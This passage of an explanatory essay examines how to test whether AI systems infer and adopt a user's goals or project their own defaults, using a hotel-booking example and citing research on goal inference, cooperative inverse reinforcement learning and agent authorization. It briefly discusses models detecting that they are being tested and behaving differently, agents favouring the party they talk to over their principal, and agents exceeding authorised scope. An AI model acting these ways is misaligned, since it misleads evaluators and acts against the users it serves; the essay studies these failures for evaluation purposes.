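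A system's default choice may also change between the first step and the test. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of research that applies psychological tests to language models, reports that models can display different values when the prompt gives them a different profile. Suppose a system falls back on its own choice for 30% of two-choice items, but with the test's wording that choice is the lounge only 60% of the time. In the other 40% of those cases, it chooses the view and is right about Priya by accident. The difference between matched and conflict scores shrinks from 30 points to 30 × (0.60 − 0.40), or 6, and the tester may conclude that the system hardly projects at all.

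To avoid this, the tester should measure the default again after the test, using the same instructions and interface. Lehr and colleagues' results for GPT-4o show how much the interface can matter.

The guests can also be too typical. If Priya is a student on a tight budget, a system may answer from what it has learned about students without considering what she booked. People who saw language models' estimates of their values in *AI and My Values* had a related complaint, and one called the result a "general persona". The tester can prevent this shortcut by pairing each description equally often with different goals, so that knowing the type of person doesn't help.

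The model may also recognise the test. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4's training data probably included well-known theory-of-mind questions, and models that pass a classic test don't always pass a reworded one. A model trained on descriptions of the broccoli experiment may choose the surprising food because that was the right answer there. New scenes about hotel rooms reduce this risk. Even then, a model might detect that it is being tested and consider the guest more carefully than it would in ordinary use. The tester could hide the scenes among routine bookings and see whether the projection rate rises.

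Answer options can also help a model by showing that the guest might want something other than the model's default. According to *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), models did much worse on the test with camera glasses when they had to describe the goal in their own words, and even the larger ones gave a relevant answer only 55% of the time. A tester should therefore ask some questions without options and count how often the model answers with its default.

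### Knowing the goal and acting on it

A system that can say what Priya wants may still book something else, because inferring a goal is different from adopting it. The system infers the goal by working out what the principal wants, and adopts it by letting that goal decide what it does on the principal's behalf. It does not have to want the same thing for itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that learns from a person's morning behaviour that the person wants coffee. The robot should help the person get coffee without wanting any itself.

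The tester measures adoption by using each scene twice, in separate conversations. In one, the system says what Priya wants, and in the other, it books her next room.

| What it says she wants | What it books | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| View | View | It inferred her goal and adopted it |
| View | Lounge | It inferred her goal but did not adopt it |
| Lounge | Lounge | It projected its own goal |
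| Lounge | View | Its answer and its booking relied on different information, or one was a slip |

The conversations have to be separate because a system that has just written "She wants a view" may book the room with the view only to be consistent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system names the right goal in 90 of 100 conflict scenes but books the right room in only 65. That means it named the right goal but booked the wrong room in at least 25 scenes. The tester should also check the bookings on matched items, because a system that often gets those wrong may just be bad at using the booking page.

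A wrong booking may also serve someone other than the system. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that AI agents tend to help whoever they are talking to, which is a mistake when a user has sent them to deal with somebody else. If the system books the lounge by default and a hotel clerk also recommends the lounge, the tester can't tell whether the system followed its default or the clerk. If the clerk recommends the bath instead, the system will book the lounge if it follows its default and the bath if it follows the clerk.

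*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) studied whether reasoning about another mind changes what a model does. In its benchmark, MOSAIC, two computer-controlled agents share a virtual room with two boxes, one of which contains money. One agent knows which box has the money and has to help or mislead the other by moving, looking, making facial expressions and speaking. In half the trials, it is told to consider what the other agent will believe, and in the other half, to act directly on its own preferences.

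When the agents compete, these instructions should lead to opposite results. An agent that ignores the other's beliefs will walk towards the money and give its location away, while one that considers them will lead the other to the empty box. But the instructions didn't reliably produce the expected difference among the 11 vision-language models tested. Even when one of the larger models consistently moved and looked towards the right box, the other agent didn't reliably follow. A system with a separate component for representing beliefs succeeded in all conditions.

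The paper's title suggests that the models understood each other's beliefs but didn't act on them. The evidence for this is limited because the main scores measure the agents' behaviour and not their inferences, which may also have been wrong. MOSAIC also tests beliefs rather than goals, uses only openly available models with up to 15 billion parameters, and has no human scores for comparison. MOSAIC is still a good reason to measure actions directly, since a tester can't assume that prompting a model to consider another person's mind will make it act on that person's goal.

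### Why a shared reward leaves no room for the question

*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, defines a game in which a robot has to learn what a human wants. Both receive the same reward, so their goals don't differ as this test requires. The reward depends on a parameter, θ, that describes the human's preferences and that only the human knows. The robot therefore has a reason to learn about θ, and the human has a reason to teach it.

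In one example, a human wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If θ is 0.2, the paperclips are worth 18, the staples 72 and the mixture 50, so a robot that knows θ will make staples.

This robot can be wrong about θ, but it can't project its own goal onto the human, because it has no goal that could differ from the human's. A robot that started out convinced that everyone prefers paperclips might behave as if it were projecting, but it would be acting on a belief about people, not a preference of its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that misalignment in AI comes entirely from the robot's lack of information, since designers who knew the right reward could program it in. This is sensible for the robot they want to build, but a language model can have defaults that nobody chose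 to give it.

To pose the question, we have to give the robot a preference of its own. Suppose its own θ is 0.9, so it strongly favours paperclips. It could go wrong in two ways:

- **Failing to infer.** It lets its own preference affect its estimate of the human's, and concludes that the human's θ is 0.62. It then tries to serve the human.
- **Failing to adopt.** It knows that the human's θ is 0.2, but gives its own preference 60% of the weight when it decides. The result is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9, which is also 0.62.

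If each paperclip is worth 0.62, making paperclips is worth about 56, the mixture 50 and staples 34, so the robot makes 90 paperclips in both cases. An observer who saw only the paperclips could not tell which robot had made them, but better information about the human would help only the robot that failed to infer the human's goal.

The same ambiguity arises when an AI agent does more than its principal authorised. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform, and asks whether the instruction carries unstated limits. An agent that breaks such a limit may not have realised that the user would object, or it may have known and done it anyway. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) introduces a benchmark that measures whether agents stay within their authorised scope, regardless of whether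 they cause harm. But overstepping alone doesn't show whether an agent failed to infer what its principal wanted or failed to adopt it.
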